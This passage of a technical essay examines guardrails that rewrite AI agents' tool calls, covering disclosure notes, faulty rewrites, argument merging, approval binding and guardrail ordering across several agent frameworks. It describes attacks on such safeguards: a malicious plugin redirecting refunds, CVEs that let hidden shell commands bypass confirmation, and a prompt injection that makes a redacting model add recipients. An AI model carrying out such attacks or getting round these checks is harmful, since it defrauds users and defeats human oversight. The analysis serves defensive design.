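These predictions are inferences from what each transcript contains, and they don't show how often a real agent would check the order or pay the difference. Tallam's measurements don't show this either, because they involved no live agent. A direct test would give agents the same refund tasks with each of the three transcripts and count the false reports and repeat payments.

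### What current frameworks show the model

A Claude Code hook can disclose a rewrite to the model, but only if the developer uses the right field. A hook that returns changed arguments with "allow" can also return a reason. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows the model the reason for a "deny" but writes the reason for an "allow" only to the debug log. A developer who explains a rewrite only in the reason field is therefore rewriting silently, possibly without realising it.

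`additionalContext` is the field that reaches the model. Claude Code puts the field's text next to the tool's result, and the model reads it at the next step. For the refund, a hook could return the amount 200, the decision "allow" and this note: "The refund tool received amount 200 instead of 450. The limit is 200 per order."

Anthropic recommends wording the note as a factual statement, because text that looks like a system command from outside the conversation can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection. The model then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as information. By that advice, "The refund tool received amount 200" is safer than "SYSTEM: tell the customer that the refund was 200".

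If the note is over 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model the file's location and a preview of up to 2,000 characters. The model can open the file but gets no instruction to do so. A hook that rewrites a long document should therefore start the note with a short description of the change and put any full comparison of the two versions after it.

The note doesn't appear in the user's chat, so the hook has to fill in a separate field, `systemMessage`, to inform the user. If the hook fills in only `systemMessage`, the user sees a warning that the refund was 200, while the model's replies still give the amount as 450.

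Claude Code saves notes with the session and replays them when the user resumes it, without running the hook again for past turns. A note such as "The refund tool received amount 200" will still be true a month later, but "The limit is 200 per order" may not be if the shop has changed its policy.

#### Notes written after the tool has run

The approval function in Anthropic's software kit runs after the PreToolUse hooks, so those hooks can't describe a change that a user makes to a call during approval. A hook that runs after the tool can describe it.

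Anthropic calls this later event PostToolUse, and its hook receives both the arguments sent to the tool and the result. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* explains that the two events for a call share an identifier. A developer could save the proposed arguments under that identifier before the call runs, compare them with the executed arguments afterwards, and attach a note if they differ. PostToolUse runs only after a successful call, so failed calls need a second hook on a separate event.

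A PostToolUse hook can also replace the tool's result before the model reads it. A developer could use this to change "refund issued" to "refunded 200, lowered from 450 to the limit of 200". The same feature could make matters worse by changing "refunded 200" to "refunded 450" to match the original call. Hiding the change does no harm in the port-switching monitor of Aceto and colleagues, where nobody needs to know the port number, but a customer needs to know the size of a refund.

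Sometimes the tool's result reveals the change. In another of Anthropic's examples, a hook adds `/sandbox` to the start of every path the agent writes to. The writing tool's result then contains the sandbox path instead of the one the model requested. The model could use the new path from then on, although it would have to infer why the path had changed.

In one situation, Claude Code can tell the model about a rewrite without the developer's help. In auto mode, a classifier reviews calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If a hook changes a call after that review, Claude Code may deny the changed call, and in some kinds of session the denial gives the hook's change as the reason. The denial is meant to stop a call that the classifier never reviewed, so it doesn't help with ordinary rewrites that go on to run.

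#### Copilot

GitHub's Copilot SDK has a similar `additionalContext` field, which adds text to the conversation. A hook can return it together with changed arguments, but GitHub's example of a rewrite, which sets a default time limit for shell commands, returns no note. GitHub doesn't specify in its description of the hook whether the conversation keeps the original or modified arguments.

The kit also has a `suppressOutput` setting that keeps a tool's output out of the conversation. GitHub suggests it for tools that return very long results, but warns that the model won't see them. Combined with a silent rewrite, this setting would hide output that could have revealed the change. For example, the agent that wrote to `/sandbox` would no longer see the new path.

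### Changes that never took effect

The mismatch can also go the other way, when a guardrail changes a call but the framework runs the original. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported this problem on the company's forum in *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*. The user's hook returned new content for a file, but Cursor wrote the model's original text. A reply on behalf of Cursor confirmed the fault. For the file-writing tool, only changes to the file's path took effect, while for shell commands, changes to the command, working directory and time limit all worked.

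In *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool*, another user reported the same problem with Cursor's `Task` tool, which hands a task to a second agent. The hook changed the second agent's instructions, but that agent received the original ones, and Cursor gave no error or warning.

In these cases the guardrail's developer, not the model, is wrong about the call, and a disclosure note could mislead the model. For example, a hook might remove a password from a file and add the note "The password was removed before the file was saved". If the framework discards the change, the file still contains the password. The model, which might otherwise have warned the user, now tells them that the file is safe to share.

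Claude Code could produce a similar false note for commands from its Monitor tool, because it ignores changes to them from a hook registered only for the shell. A note based on the executed call avoids this problem because it describes what the tool received. For Claude Code, this is a reason to write the note in a PostToolUse hook rather than when the guardrail makes the change.

### When the model needs no notice

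Many rewrites don't need a note. One way to tell is to check whether the model's later account of the call would still be true. If a guardrail changes order "#1182" to order 1182, the model might say, "I refunded 150 on order 1182," which is true of both the proposed call and the executed one. If the guardrail lowers a refund from 450 to 200, the model would be wrong to say, "I refunded 450."

Claude Code makes harmless changes of this kind. Before any hook runs, it converts shortened and relative file paths to full paths that lead to the same files, so that the agent can't get around a rule about a folder by writing the path differently. Adding a note every time the agent opened a file would lengthen the transcript and could make the model more likely to overlook a note about a refund.

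The need to protect credentials is the strongest argument against automatic disclosure. Anthropic lists adding credentials as one use of hooks. The shop's guardrail replaces the name PAYMENTS_KEY with the real key so that the key stays out of the transcript, but a framework that reported every executed call in full would put the key in the transcript. Claude Code would also save that report, including the key, in the session's file on disk.

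The shop could still tell the model about the rewrite in general terms, with a line in the agent's standing instructions such as "Write PAYMENTS_KEY, and the system will supply the key." This explains what will happen to the model's calls without revealing the secret. The same approach works for a sandbox that applies to every file the agent writes. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's standing instruction file for information that never changes, and the text that hooks add for information about the current situation. Notice of a refund cut from 450 to 200 belongs in the hook's text, because the change depends on the amount in that call.

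Some rewrites need a note only when they affect the result. GitHub's default time limit of 30 seconds makes no difference to a command that finishes in two. If it stops a software build that needs ten minutes, a note about the limit would be useful, because the model didn't set the limit and may start changing working code to fix the failure.

Even when a rewrite hides something from the recipient, the model can learn about the change without seeing the secret again. When the guardrail removes a card number from the email to the courier, the collection goes ahead as planned. But the customer may later ask whether the shop gave the courier their card details. If the model has only its original call to rely on, it would say yes. A note reading "The email was sent without the card number" lets it answer correctly.

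## How can the rewrite itself be wrong?

A rewrite can be wrong even when the model is told about it, because a developer writes the rule in advance and the guardrail applies it to calls the developer never saw. The rule will make some of those calls worse, even when nobody is attacking the system.

### Valid calls that help nobody

The documentation of Strands Agents includes a short redactor for outgoing email. It searches the message body for three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, the usual format of a US social security number, and replaces each match with "[REDACTED]". The pattern tests only the shape of the number. Suppose the shop's agent orders a spare part from a supplier whose part numbers happen to have the same shape:

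- **Proposed call:** email(to supplier, subject "Spare part", body "Please send part 114-20-3391")
- **Executed call:** email(to supplier, subject "Spare part", body "Please send part [REDACTED]")

The supplier receives a well-formed email and can't act on it, and the edit has protected nobody's privacy.

The same redactor misses real social security numbers. Its pattern doesn't match "123 45 6789", written with spaces, or "SSN123-45-6789", because it requires a word boundary before the first digit. The redactor also edits only the body, so an email to payroll with the subject "Form for 123-45-6789" and the body "See attached" goes out unchanged. Strands presents the code as an example of its transform decision, but a developer who copies it gets both kinds of error.

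Lowering a number to a limit can fail in a similar way. Suppose the shop's cheapest courier accepts parcels of up to 5 kg, and a guardrail changes buy_label(order 1182, weight 7) to buy_label(order 1182, weight 5). The shop pays for a valid label, but the parcel still weighs 7 kg and the courier refuses it. Lowering the number can work for a refund, because the shop decides how much to pay, but not for a factual value such as a parcel's weight.

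A redirected call can do harm in its new location. If an agent tries to delete old orders from a live database and a guardrail redirects the call to a test copy, the test copy loses rows that a developer may have needed. Denying the call would have left both databases unchanged.

### Arguments that no longer fit together

Changing one argument can make it contradict another. The refund tool might also take a list of the returned items:

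- **Proposed call:** refund(order 1182, amount 450, items [lamp 300, shade 150])
- **Executed call:** refund(order 1182, amount 200, items [lamp 300, shade 150])

The items still add up to 450, so a strict tool would reject the call, while a lenient one might pay 200 and mark both items as fully refunded. Claude Code's tool for asking the user questions has this kind of dependency, because it stores each answer under the exact text of its question. If a hook shortened a question but supplied the answer under the old wording, the answer would not match any question.

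An edit can also produce a value of the wrong type. If a redactor changes charge(card 4929118400327716) to charge(card "[removed]"), the payment tool receives text instead of a card number. According to Anthropic, Claude Code validates the model's arguments before any hook runs, so that check cannot catch a mistake that a hook introduces.

#### Shell commands edited as text

A shell command is a single text argument with a grammar of its own, so small edits can change what runs. Many of the documented faults come from tools that rewrite commands to save money. One of them, rtk, shortens the output of commands before the model reads it. Its hook puts `rtk` in front of commands that it recognises. GitHub's *bug(rewrite): hook rewrites left-hand side of piped commands, breaking downstream filters* (2026) describes what happens when the agent looks for running Python programs:

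- **Proposed command:** `ps aux | grep python | grep -v grep`
- **Executed command:** `rtk ps aux | grep python | grep -v grep`

Each vertical bar, or pipe, passes one command's output to the next. Because rtk reformats the list of programs, the search that follows no longer finds a match, and the command prints nothing. An agent checking whether a program was still running would conclude that it had stopped.

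Line breaks cause trouble too, because a shell treats each line as a separate command. In a fix for tokf, another output filter, mpecan (2026) describes how the tool dropped the line breaks when it rewrote a multi-line command. `head -1` followed by `echo` on the next line became `head -1echo`, which is not a valid command. GitHub's *rtk rewrite mishandles newline-separated (multi-line) commands* (2026) reports that rtk appeared to process only the first line.

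A rewriter may parse the agent's command as its own options. GitHub's *Security* (2026) reports that rtk's hook script passed the proposed command to rtk without marking where rtk's own options ended. If the model proposed `--help`, rtk printed its help text and reported success. The hook then returned that text as the new command, and Claude Code's shell tried to run it.

Quotation marks can break the hook's reply. Crush's *Hooks*, the hook documentation for a terminal coding agent, includes a sample script that removes secrets from commands. The script puts the cleaned command between quotation marks in a JSON reply without escaping any quotation marks in the command. A command such as `git commit -m "fix total"` therefore produces invalid JSON.

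The consequences depend on how the framework treats a failed hook. In Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, a malformed reply produces only a warning by default, according to Mistral's *Hooks*. If a Vibe hook had the same fault as the sample script, a command containing both a secret and quotation marks would run with the secret still in it. Vibe's `strict` setting turns such failures into denials. A developer can prevent the fault by building the reply with `jq`, a JSON tool that escapes special characters, as Anthropic does in one of its examples.

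A rewriter can also leave commands it cannot parse unchanged. rtk once corrupted commands inside `$(...)`, a construct that inserts one command's output into another, but it now leaves them unedited, according to a GitHub issue. This is reasonable for a tool that shortens output, since the only loss is a longer transcript. A redactor that did the same would let the private data through, so it should deny the call instead.

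### Replacing or merging arguments

Even a correct edit can produce different calls in different frameworks. Claude Code replaces the whole set of arguments with what the hook returns. Crush is otherwise compatible with Claude Code's hooks, but it deliberately merges the returned fields into the original arguments. The first row below is Crush's own example, and the others use the shop's tools.

| Proposed call | Hook returns | Executed call if the framework replaces | Executed call if the framework merges |
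|---|---|---|---|
| bash(command "npm test", timeout 60000) | command "bun test" | bash(command "bun test") | bash(command "bun test", timeout 60000) |
| refund(order 1182, amount 450) | amount 200 | refund(amount 200) | refund(order 1182, amount 200) |
| email(to customer, cc all_staff, body "Sorry") | to customer, body "Sorry" | email(to customer, body "Sorry") | email(to customer, cc all_staff, body "Sorry") |
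| refund(order 1182, payment {amount 450, currency "EUR"}) | payment {amount 200} | refund(payment {amount 200}) | refund(order 1182, payment {amount 200}) |

With replacement, the refund in the second row has no order number, so the tool will probably return an error. The test command's missing time limit is harder to notice, because the command can still run with the default. In the third row, the hook leaves out the `cc` field to stop the copy to all staff, but with merging, the framework restores the field and sends the copy. The currency in the last row disappears even with merging, because Crush merges only the outermost fields and replaces anything nested inside them.

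A developer can't tell from the field's name whether its contents will be merged into the original arguments or replace them. Google's Gemini CLI and Tabnine both call the field `hookSpecificOutput.tool_input`, but Gemini CLI's *Hooks reference* specifies merging, while Tabnine's *Event Reference* specifies replacement and tells developers to copy the original arguments before changing any. Mistral's Vibe also replaces the arguments, as does the older hook system described in Visual Studio Code's *Legacy Local hooks reference*.

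Some guides for Claude Code wrongly say that a hook's changes are merged into the original input. The help text for PowerShell Gallery's *Write-ClaudeHookUpdatedInput*, a helper function for writing hooks, says that any fields developers don't specify keep their original values. *Hook Stdout Schema Reference* also describes the fields as merged. Anthropic's documentation contradicts both, although its sample reply contains only one changed field, so a reader could easily assume a merge.

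One developer describes making this mistake in *PreToolUse Hooks Do Not Work with Task Tool*. The hook was supposed to add information to the instructions for a second agent, but it returned only the new instructions. Claude Code lost the field that named the type of agent and reported "Agent type 'undefined' not found". Anthropic's replacement rule would cause that loss. The developer also concludes that Claude Code never ran the hook for this tool, which is hard to reconcile with the error.

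Copying every field back doesn't always help, because the framework may not pass every field to the hook. Cursor confirmed a fault of this kind in *preToolUse hook drops line range parameters (offset/limit) on ReadFile tool calls (v3.2.18)*. The agent asked to read part of a file, but the hook received only the file's path, so it had no line range to copy.

A framework can lose arguments even when the developer doesn't change them. Anthropic's *Fix* corrects a fault of this kind in its Python SDK. When a developer's approval function allowed a call without changes, the SDK still sent a field for changed arguments, and some external tools received an empty set of arguments instead of the ones the model had written.

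Merging can also undo an edit when two hooks change the same field. Crush runs its hooks in parallel on the original call, then merges their changes in a fixed order. If one hook removes a card number from an email's body and a hook later in the order adds a signature, the second hook's version replaces the first's, and the email still contains the card number. Vibe and Strands avoid this by passing each hook's edits to the next hook.

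### Attacks on the rewriter

A hostile plugin that can only deny calls can stop the shop from paying refunds. If it can rewrite them, it can steal the money:

- **Proposed call:** refund(order 1182, amount 150, to "original card")
- **Executed call:** refund(order 1182, amount 150, to "gift card 7731")

The order is real and the amount is under the limit, so a guardrail that checked only those two values would allow the call even if it ran again after the edit. If a staff member had approved the original refund, the plugin's edit would have sent the money to someone else under that approval.

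An attacker can also exploit a flaw in a non-malicious rewriter. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54555* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, concerns versions of rtk before 0.42.2. rtk splits a command into parts to check permissions, but it missed some of the ways a shell can start a second command. An attacker could therefore hide a second command after a permitted one, such as `git`. rtk's hook returned "allow", and the hidden command ran without the user's confirmation.

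Here the hook had approved the whole command as well as editing it. Crush's documentation advises developers to leave out "allow" when a hook is only meant to rewrite a call, so that the call still goes through the normal permission checks, but its sample for removing secrets returns "allow".

MITRE's *CVE-2026-55249* (2026) describes a flaw in rtk's plugin for OpenClaw. To work out the rewrite, the plugin started a shell and inserted the proposed command into the shell's instructions without sanitizing it. An attacker could write the command so that part of it ran before rtk started. A guardrail that denied the command afterwards could not have prevented this. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55249* lists the agent's prompt as one possible route for the attack.

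A language model that writes the edits would add another weakness, because it has to read text that an attacker may control. Suppose the agent forwards a customer's complaint to the warehouse, and a second model first removes personal details from the email. The complaint could contain a prompt injection that tricks the second model into adding an outside address to the recipients, which would create a call the agent never proposed. If the second model could only allow or deny calls, the attacker could at most get a wrong verdict on the agent's own call.

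This risk is an inference, since the flaws in rtk were in ordinary code. Anthropic does guard against a related problem with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Developers can attach notes for the classifier to a tool's result, and Anthropic warns them not to copy untrusted text into those notes.

### Limiting what a rewrite can do

A framework can validate the arguments again after an edit. Mistral's Vibe checks the replacement against the tool's *schema*, its formal list of arguments and their types, and denies the call if the check fails. This would catch a refund with no order number, or the text "[removed]" in a numeric field. It would not catch the unusable part number, since any text is a valid email body. It also catches few errors in shell commands, because both `head -1` and `head -1echo` are valid text. A rule such as "the items must add up to the amount" usually needs a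 separate check in the tool.

The framework can also limit which fields each guardrail can change. A refund guardrail might be allowed to change only `amount`, with the framework copying every other field from the proposed call. This removes the choice between replacing and merging, and it stops the guardrail from changing the destination card. The framework should reject an edit to any other field rather than ignore it, as Cursor's file-writing tool did with changes to a file's content. For content that must never reach the disk, Cursor recommends in its forum reply denying the call and asking the agent to submit a corrected version.

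A stricter rule would accept only edits that narrow the call. For every argument i, the developer declares an order ⪯ᵢ, and the framework accepts a rewrite r only if

r(x)ᵢ ⪯ᵢ xᵢ for every i.

For a refund, the rule could be that the new amount must be less than or equal to the original, and that the order number and destination must stay the same. For an email, the new list of recipients would have to be a subset of the old one. Ordinary code can check these rules without relying on the rewriter. A model misled by a prompt injection could then remove recipients but not add any.

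The direction of the order depends on the argument:

| Edit | Does it narrow the call? |
|---|---|
| Lower a refund from 450 to 200 | Yes |
| Remove `all_staff` from an email's recipients | Yes |
| Change "delete logs older than 90 days" to "older than 30 days" | No, it deletes more logs |
| Write to `/tmp/sandbox/report.txt` instead of `/tmp/report.txt` | No, it writes a different file |

Like soundness and transparency, the rule allows a refund of 1 in place of 450. Adding a credential or converting "#1182" to 1182 doesn't narrow anything, so such edits need their own rules. Shell commands have no simple order, because a shorter command can do more damage. For example, shortening `rm -r build/tmp` to `rm -r build` makes it delete the whole build folder.

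Administrators can also control who installs a rewriter. Claude Code's `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting blocks hooks from users, projects and plugins, except plugins that the administrator has forced on. Mistral's Vibe loads a project's hooks only if the user has trusted the folder. A project hook then replaces any personal hook of the same name, so a project could disable a user's guardrail by reusing its name. According to GitHub, its Copilot command-line agent automatically loads hook files from a folder in the repository. Anyone who can edit those files may be able to rewrite the agent's calls, so a team that uses the agent should review changes to that folder as carefully as changes to its permissions.

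## Which version of the call was checked, approved and logged?

A guardrail's verdict applies to the call it read. If another guardrail changes the arguments afterwards, the tool receives an unchecked call. This can happen even when both guardrails work as intended.

### An approved email with an extra recipient

Suppose the shop has two guardrails on outgoing email. An *authoriser* allows an email only if every recipient is the customer or a member of staff. A rewriter copies an outside reviews agency into every email about a delivery, so the agency can ask the customer for a rating.

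1. The model writes email(to customer, subject "Delivery of order 1182", body *with the customer's home address*).
2. The authoriser finds only the customer among the recipients and returns "allow".
3. The rewriter adds `reviews_agency` to the copy line.
4. The email tool sends the customer's address to both recipients.

If V is the authoriser's check, x the proposed arguments and r(x) the rewritten ones, then step 2 established that V(x) = allow, but the shop needed V(r(x)) = allow. The first implies the second only if the rewriter changes nothing that the authoriser reads. A rewriter that corrected spelling in the subject line could safely run after this authoriser. Programmers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". A common case is a file that changes after a program checks it but before the program opens it.

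Here the shop could run the rewriter first, so that the authoriser reads the agency's address and denies the email. This order works for checks on what the tool will do, which need the rewritten call, but checks on how the agent is behaving need the call it proposed. Suppose one guardrail removes card numbers from emails and another counts the agent's attempts to send card numbers, because a sudden rise may indicate a prompt injection. If the removal runs first, the count stays at zero.

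### How Claude Code reviews a changed call

Claude Code's auto mode may deny a call when a hook changes its arguments without returning a decision, because the classifier on Anthropic's server has reviewed only the model's version. Anthropic documents a way for the model to get the changed version reviewed in interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions that connect directly to Anthropic's API.

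With the shop's email, the sequence would be:

1. The server reviews the email to the customer alone.
2. The hook adds the agency, and Claude Code denies the changed email.
3. In its next response, the model proposes the email again, this time with the agency on the copy line.
4. The server reviews this version.
5. The hook runs again. It can deny the call or send it to the user, but Claude Code drops any new changes to the arguments.

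The last step ensures that the tool receives what the server reviewed. It also prevents a rewriter from applying the same edit twice. A hook that puts `/sandbox` in front of every path would otherwise change the path in the model's second attempt to `/sandbox/sandbox/report.txt`.

This procedure requires an extra model turn, and the model may not propose the changed call. The model also needs the changed arguments in its context to repeat them exactly, so a hook that inserts a payment key could not use this procedure without revealing the key to the model.

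Anthropic exempts many common rewrites. In the same kinds of session, a command hook from a settings file or a plugin's hooks file can change calls to the shell tools Bash and PowerShell, and to Monitor, Edit, Write and NotebookEdit, without causing this denial. These tools can still trigger it, for example if a hook changed an earlier call in the same response or if a Bash command asks to run outside the sandbox. Anthropic tells developers they don't need to change a hook because of the denial unless the model reports that auto mode couldn't check the call.

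A hook can also return "ask" to request a human decision. In auto mode, this normally sends the call to the user instead of the classifier. If Claude Code's own checks also flag the call, as they do for writes to protected paths, the classifier can deny it before the user sees it. Claude Code also shows no prompt for the tool that delivers a second agent's report, and the report goes through even if the classifier rejects it, so a hook can stop it only by returning "deny".

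### Tying an approval to the arguments

A person's approval can go out of date in the same way as a classifier's. *Approval binding* limits the approval to the exact arguments that were reviewed. A framework can do this by preventing later changes or by comparing the final call with the approved one.

#### Freezing the arguments

OpenClaw runs its plugins in order of priority, and any of them can return new arguments until one requests approval. That request freezes the arguments, so plugins that run later can still block the call but cannot change it. If the user doesn't answer, OpenClaw denies the call.

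Once a plugin has requested approval for a refund, a malicious plugin that runs later cannot redirect the money to a gift card. Useful later changes have no effect either, so a plugin that redacts card numbers must run before any plugin that asks for approval.

Freezing the arguments doesn't guarantee that the user saw them. The plugin that requests approval writes the request's title and description, but OpenClaw gives each plugin a copy of the original call, without the changes that earlier plugins returned. In the email example, an earlier plugin could add the agency, and the plugin requesting approval could then write "Send delivery details to the customer?" OpenClaw would freeze the version that includes the agency. Unless the approval screen displays those arguments separately, the user would approve the email without knowing that the agency had been added.

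The user may also be able to answer "allow always", which covers more than the call on the screen. A plugin can list the answers it accepts, so a developer who wants a new decision on every refund can leave out "allow always".

#### Matching the approval to the call

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the approval with the call. Its guardrail checks tool calls against policies written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. When a policy requires the user's confirmation, the program running the agent prepares a record of the action, its arguments, the resource it affects, the details shown to the user and the current *state revision*. This is a digest, or short fingerprint, of the stored data on which the decision depends.

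Let a be a confirmation for call c_a in state s_a. The guardrail accepts it for a later call c in state s only if

c = c_a, s = s_a, and nobody has used or revoked a.

Each condition rules out a different mistake. If a rewriter raises the refund from 150 to 180, the call no longer matches. If a colleague refunds the same order while the customer is deciding, the state no longer matches. If the agent sends the refund twice, the first call has already used the confirmation. Including the details shown to the user also deals with the misleading description in the OpenClaw example, provided the program records what was actually on the screen.

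The payment service may also pay a refund but lose its connection before it can report success, so the agent tries again. The guardrail built by Sankar and colleagues therefore records a reservation before it runs the tool, and the reservation alone makes a single-use operation unavailable. If the outcome remains unknown, the reservation stays in place and the system doesn't retry automatically.

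For one group of test applications, Sankar and colleagues also require a confirmation less than ten minutes old for sensitive changes. Publishing content or placing an order needs both this confirmation and an independent review of the exact content. The review shows that a second party approved the content, but not that the content is correct.

The Lean proofs establish that a valid, unused confirmation exists, but they don't cover the step that turns an ordinary conversation into a confirmation. If a customer writes "OK, but only the lamp", some other component has to work out what the customer agreed to. In the experiments, a language model acted as the confirmation screen, and its errors could produce false confirmations.

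Exact matching also rejects harmless edits. If a normaliser changes order "#1182" to order 1182 after the customer has confirmed, the arguments differ and the confirmation no longer applies. The developer can avoid this by normalising the call before anyone reviews it.

### When the reviewer edits the call

Some approval screens let a reviewer change the arguments before approving them. The reviewer has then seen the final version, but the automatic checks may not have run on it.

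ai-tool-guard, an open-source library that wraps tools built with Vercel's AI software kit, offers this option. It detects prompt injections, validates the arguments and evaluates the policy before it asks for approval. The reviewer can then approve, edit or deny the call. After that, the documented sequence contains only a rate limit before the tool runs.

Suppose the shop's policy sends refunds above 200 to a member of staff and forbids refunds above 1,000. The agent proposes 450. The staff member means to lower this to 400 but types 4000. The policy has already checked 450, and in the documented sequence it doesn't check the edited call. Unless the library repeats the check elsewhere, the payment tool receives a request for 4,000.

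If the framework ran the whole policy again, it would ask for approval a second time even if the staff member had typed 400 correctly, because the amount would still be above 200. The framework could instead count the edit as approval of the new arguments and repeat only the type checks and the outright prohibitions. It would also need to check the reviewer's authority, because someone allowed to approve 450 might not be allowed to approve 900.

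Stored data is more likely to change when there is a delay between the request and the approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a developer can save a paused run, wait for a decision and resume the same run later. Another employee may refund the order in the meantime, which a check of the state revision would catch. In Claude Code, a deferred call can wait for 30 days by default before the program deletes the session. The hook runs again when the session resumes, so it could look up the order first.

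Two reviewers may also answer the same request. Claude Code has a separate hook for permission requests that can run alongside the developer's own approval function, and the first to respond determines the outcome. If the hook approves the refund while a staff member is still correcting the amount, the correction comes too late.

Reviewers also need to know where an approval request came from. When a Claude Code hook returns "ask", the prompt shows whether the hook came from a settings file, a named plugin or a skill (a reusable set of instructions for the agent). OpenClaw itself attaches the plugin's identifier to an approval request, so a plugin can't pass off its request as another plugin's.

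### When several guardrails act on one call

Frameworks combine guardrails in different ways, and the same two guardrails can produce different results in each.

| | Strands Agents | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | the order in which the developer registered them | trusted policies first, then plugins by priority | all matching hooks in parallel |
| Call that each guardrail receives | the call as earlier guardrails changed it | a copy of the original | the original |
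| Precedence of decisions | deny, confirm, guide, transform, proceed | a block stops the call, even after an approval request | deny, defer, ask, allow |
| Two rewrites of one call | the second works on the result of the first | the last one wins, until a plugin requests approval | neither hook sees the other's change |

Suppose one email guardrail is a filter that denies any email containing a card number, and another is a redactor that removes card numbers. In Strands Agents, an email with a card number goes out redacted if the redactor runs first, because the filter then reads the redacted version. If the filter runs first, it denies the email. In OpenClaw, the filter reads the original in either order and blocks the email. Claude Code also denies it, because both hooks receive the original and "deny" takes precedence over every other decision.

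If every guardrail receives the original call, the authoriser can't check a recipient that the rewriter adds. Moving the authoriser to the end solves this in Strands Agents but not in OpenClaw, where even the last plugin receives the email without the agency as a recipient. An OpenClaw developer has to check the recipients elsewhere, such as in the rewriter or the email tool.

The same applies to OpenClaw's trusted policies, which run before ordinary plugins. OpenClaw recommends this tier for controls such as budget limits. A trusted policy could approve a payment of 150, and an ordinary plugin could then raise it to 450. Unless something checks the amount again, the budget limit applies only to the original 150.

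#### Two rewriters, two orders

Now suppose the shop has two rewriters for refunds. One, *cap*, lowers any amount above 200 to 200. The other, *postage*, adds 10 for return shipping. The agent proposes a refund of 450.

| Order | Each rewriter receives the previous result | Each rewriter receives 450, and the last one wins |
|---|---|---|
| cap, then postage | 450 → 200 → 210 | 460 |
| postage, then cap | 450 → 460 → 200 | 200 |

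The first column of results follows the rule in Strands Agents, and the second follows the rule in OpenClaw. When the cap runs first, the final amount exceeds the limit under both rules, by 10 in Strands Agents and by 260 in OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, the postage rewriter never receives the capped amount, so its result discards the cap.

In Claude Code, both hooks also start from 450, and the precedence of "deny" over "allow" doesn't determine which of the two amounts is used. The simplest solution is to put both calculations in a single hook, where the developer controls their order.

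The last edit also wins with the older hooks in Strands Agents. Its newer guardrails run in a fixed order, but the developer still has to choose the right order. When a call needs human approval, the safest order is to register the guardrail that asks for approval after every guardrail that rewrites arguments, so that the request can show the user the final arguments.

### Rewrite first, then validate

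Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, handles the same problem by separating guards that change requests from guards that accept or reject them. Users and programs send it descriptions of what should run, and it can pass the request to outside services called *admission webhooks* before storing the description.

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two kinds of webhook. *Mutating* webhooks run first and can change the request, for example by filling in default values. After all the changes, Kubernetes checks that the result is well formed. *Validating* webhooks then run and can reject it. Kubernetes tells developers to use a validating webhook for any policy that must apply to the final version, because another webhook may change a request after a mutating webhook has processed it.

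Suppose a company forbids programs from running as the administrator. One mutating webhook could set the right user on each program, and a later one could then add another program that runs as the administrator. KubeDojo's *Module 5.4*, a training course, therefore assigns the final decision on such a rule to a validating control.

The rewriters still need to be ordered, even with this separation. KubeDojo explains that Kubernetes may run a mutating webhook again if a later one changes the request, so each should be *idempotent*, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. The cap is idempotent because a value of 200 stays at 200 when the cap runs again, but the postage rewriter is not, because a second run would add another 10. If only the cap ran again, it would correct the first row of the table by lowering 210 to 200.

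Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy* describes a rewriter that can safely run again. The rewriter adds a helper program called `mesh-proxy` to each new group of programs, but only if the group doesn't already have one. The shop could make its postage rewriter idempotent in the same way, by recording postage in a separate field and adding it only if that field is empty.

Some administrators also restrict which guards may change requests. SUSE's admission controller for Kubernetes rejects a changed request unless an administrator has declared the policy that changed it as mutating. SUSE's *Mutating policies* advises administrators to review mutating policies, since they can introduce vulnerabilities. An agent framework could require the same declaration for plugins, so that a plugin installed as a spending check could not alter a payment.

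#### Adapting the order for agents

An agent framework could use this sequence:

1. Save the proposed call.
2. Run the rewriters in a fixed order.
3. Run guardrails that can allow or deny the result but cannot change it.
4. Ask a person to review the result if the policy requires it. If the person edits the call, return to step 3.
5. Freeze the arguments and run the tool.

Validation can catch a bad rewrite, but someone still has to fix the rewriter. With the shop's email, the rewriter would add the agency in step 2 and the authoriser would deny the email in step 3. The denial would protect the customer's address, but the customer wouldn't receive the email, even though the agent's original version was fine. With the refund, a final check would stop both 210 and 460 but wouldn't supply the correct amount, 200.

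The guardrails in step 3 should receive both the proposed call and the rewritten one. Some checks compare the two, such as the rule that a rewrite may only narrow a call and the check for a changed payment destination. The guardrail that counts attempts to send card numbers also needs the proposed call.

Corrections by a trusted component should go through the same checks. Sankar and colleagues apply this rule to *repairs*, which their software produces by correcting denied calls and proving the corrected versions acceptable. The proof holds only for the stored data and history that the software used, so a repaired call must pass the normal checks again before it runs.

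### A proposal for the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The protocol has no standard method for placing guardrails between agents and the tools and data they use, so each company builds its own. A working group is developing a standard method in a proposal called *Interceptors*, which the group's charter lists as a draft. The group also plans sample interceptors for redacting personal data, validating arguments and keeping audit logs.

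The proposal that Bloomberg's engineers presented at a developers' conference divides interceptors into validators and mutators, much as Kubernetes divides its webhooks (Bloomberg, 2026). The talk's summary lists a predictable order of execution and rules for enforcement and error handling among the things developers need to agree on (MCP Dev Summit, 2026). If tools and agents from different companies followed the same order, a developer could predict whether a validator would check the original email or the one with the agency added.

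The proposal has changed since its first version, which WorkOS, a software company, dates to November 2025. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design document from a project that filters the protocol's traffic, reports that a refined specification replaced the original in April 2026. The revision leaves client software to run a whole chain of interceptors instead of defining a protocol operation for it. Two clients could therefore run the same interceptors in different orders if one doesn't use the standard chain code.

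An experimental Go library documented on pkg.go.dev includes such a chain. When the chain stops early, the library records which interceptor stopped it, the reason, the phase, and whether the cause was a validation, a mutation or a timeout. A developer can then tell a call that broke a rule from one that a faulty rewriter could not process.

### What the audit record must hold

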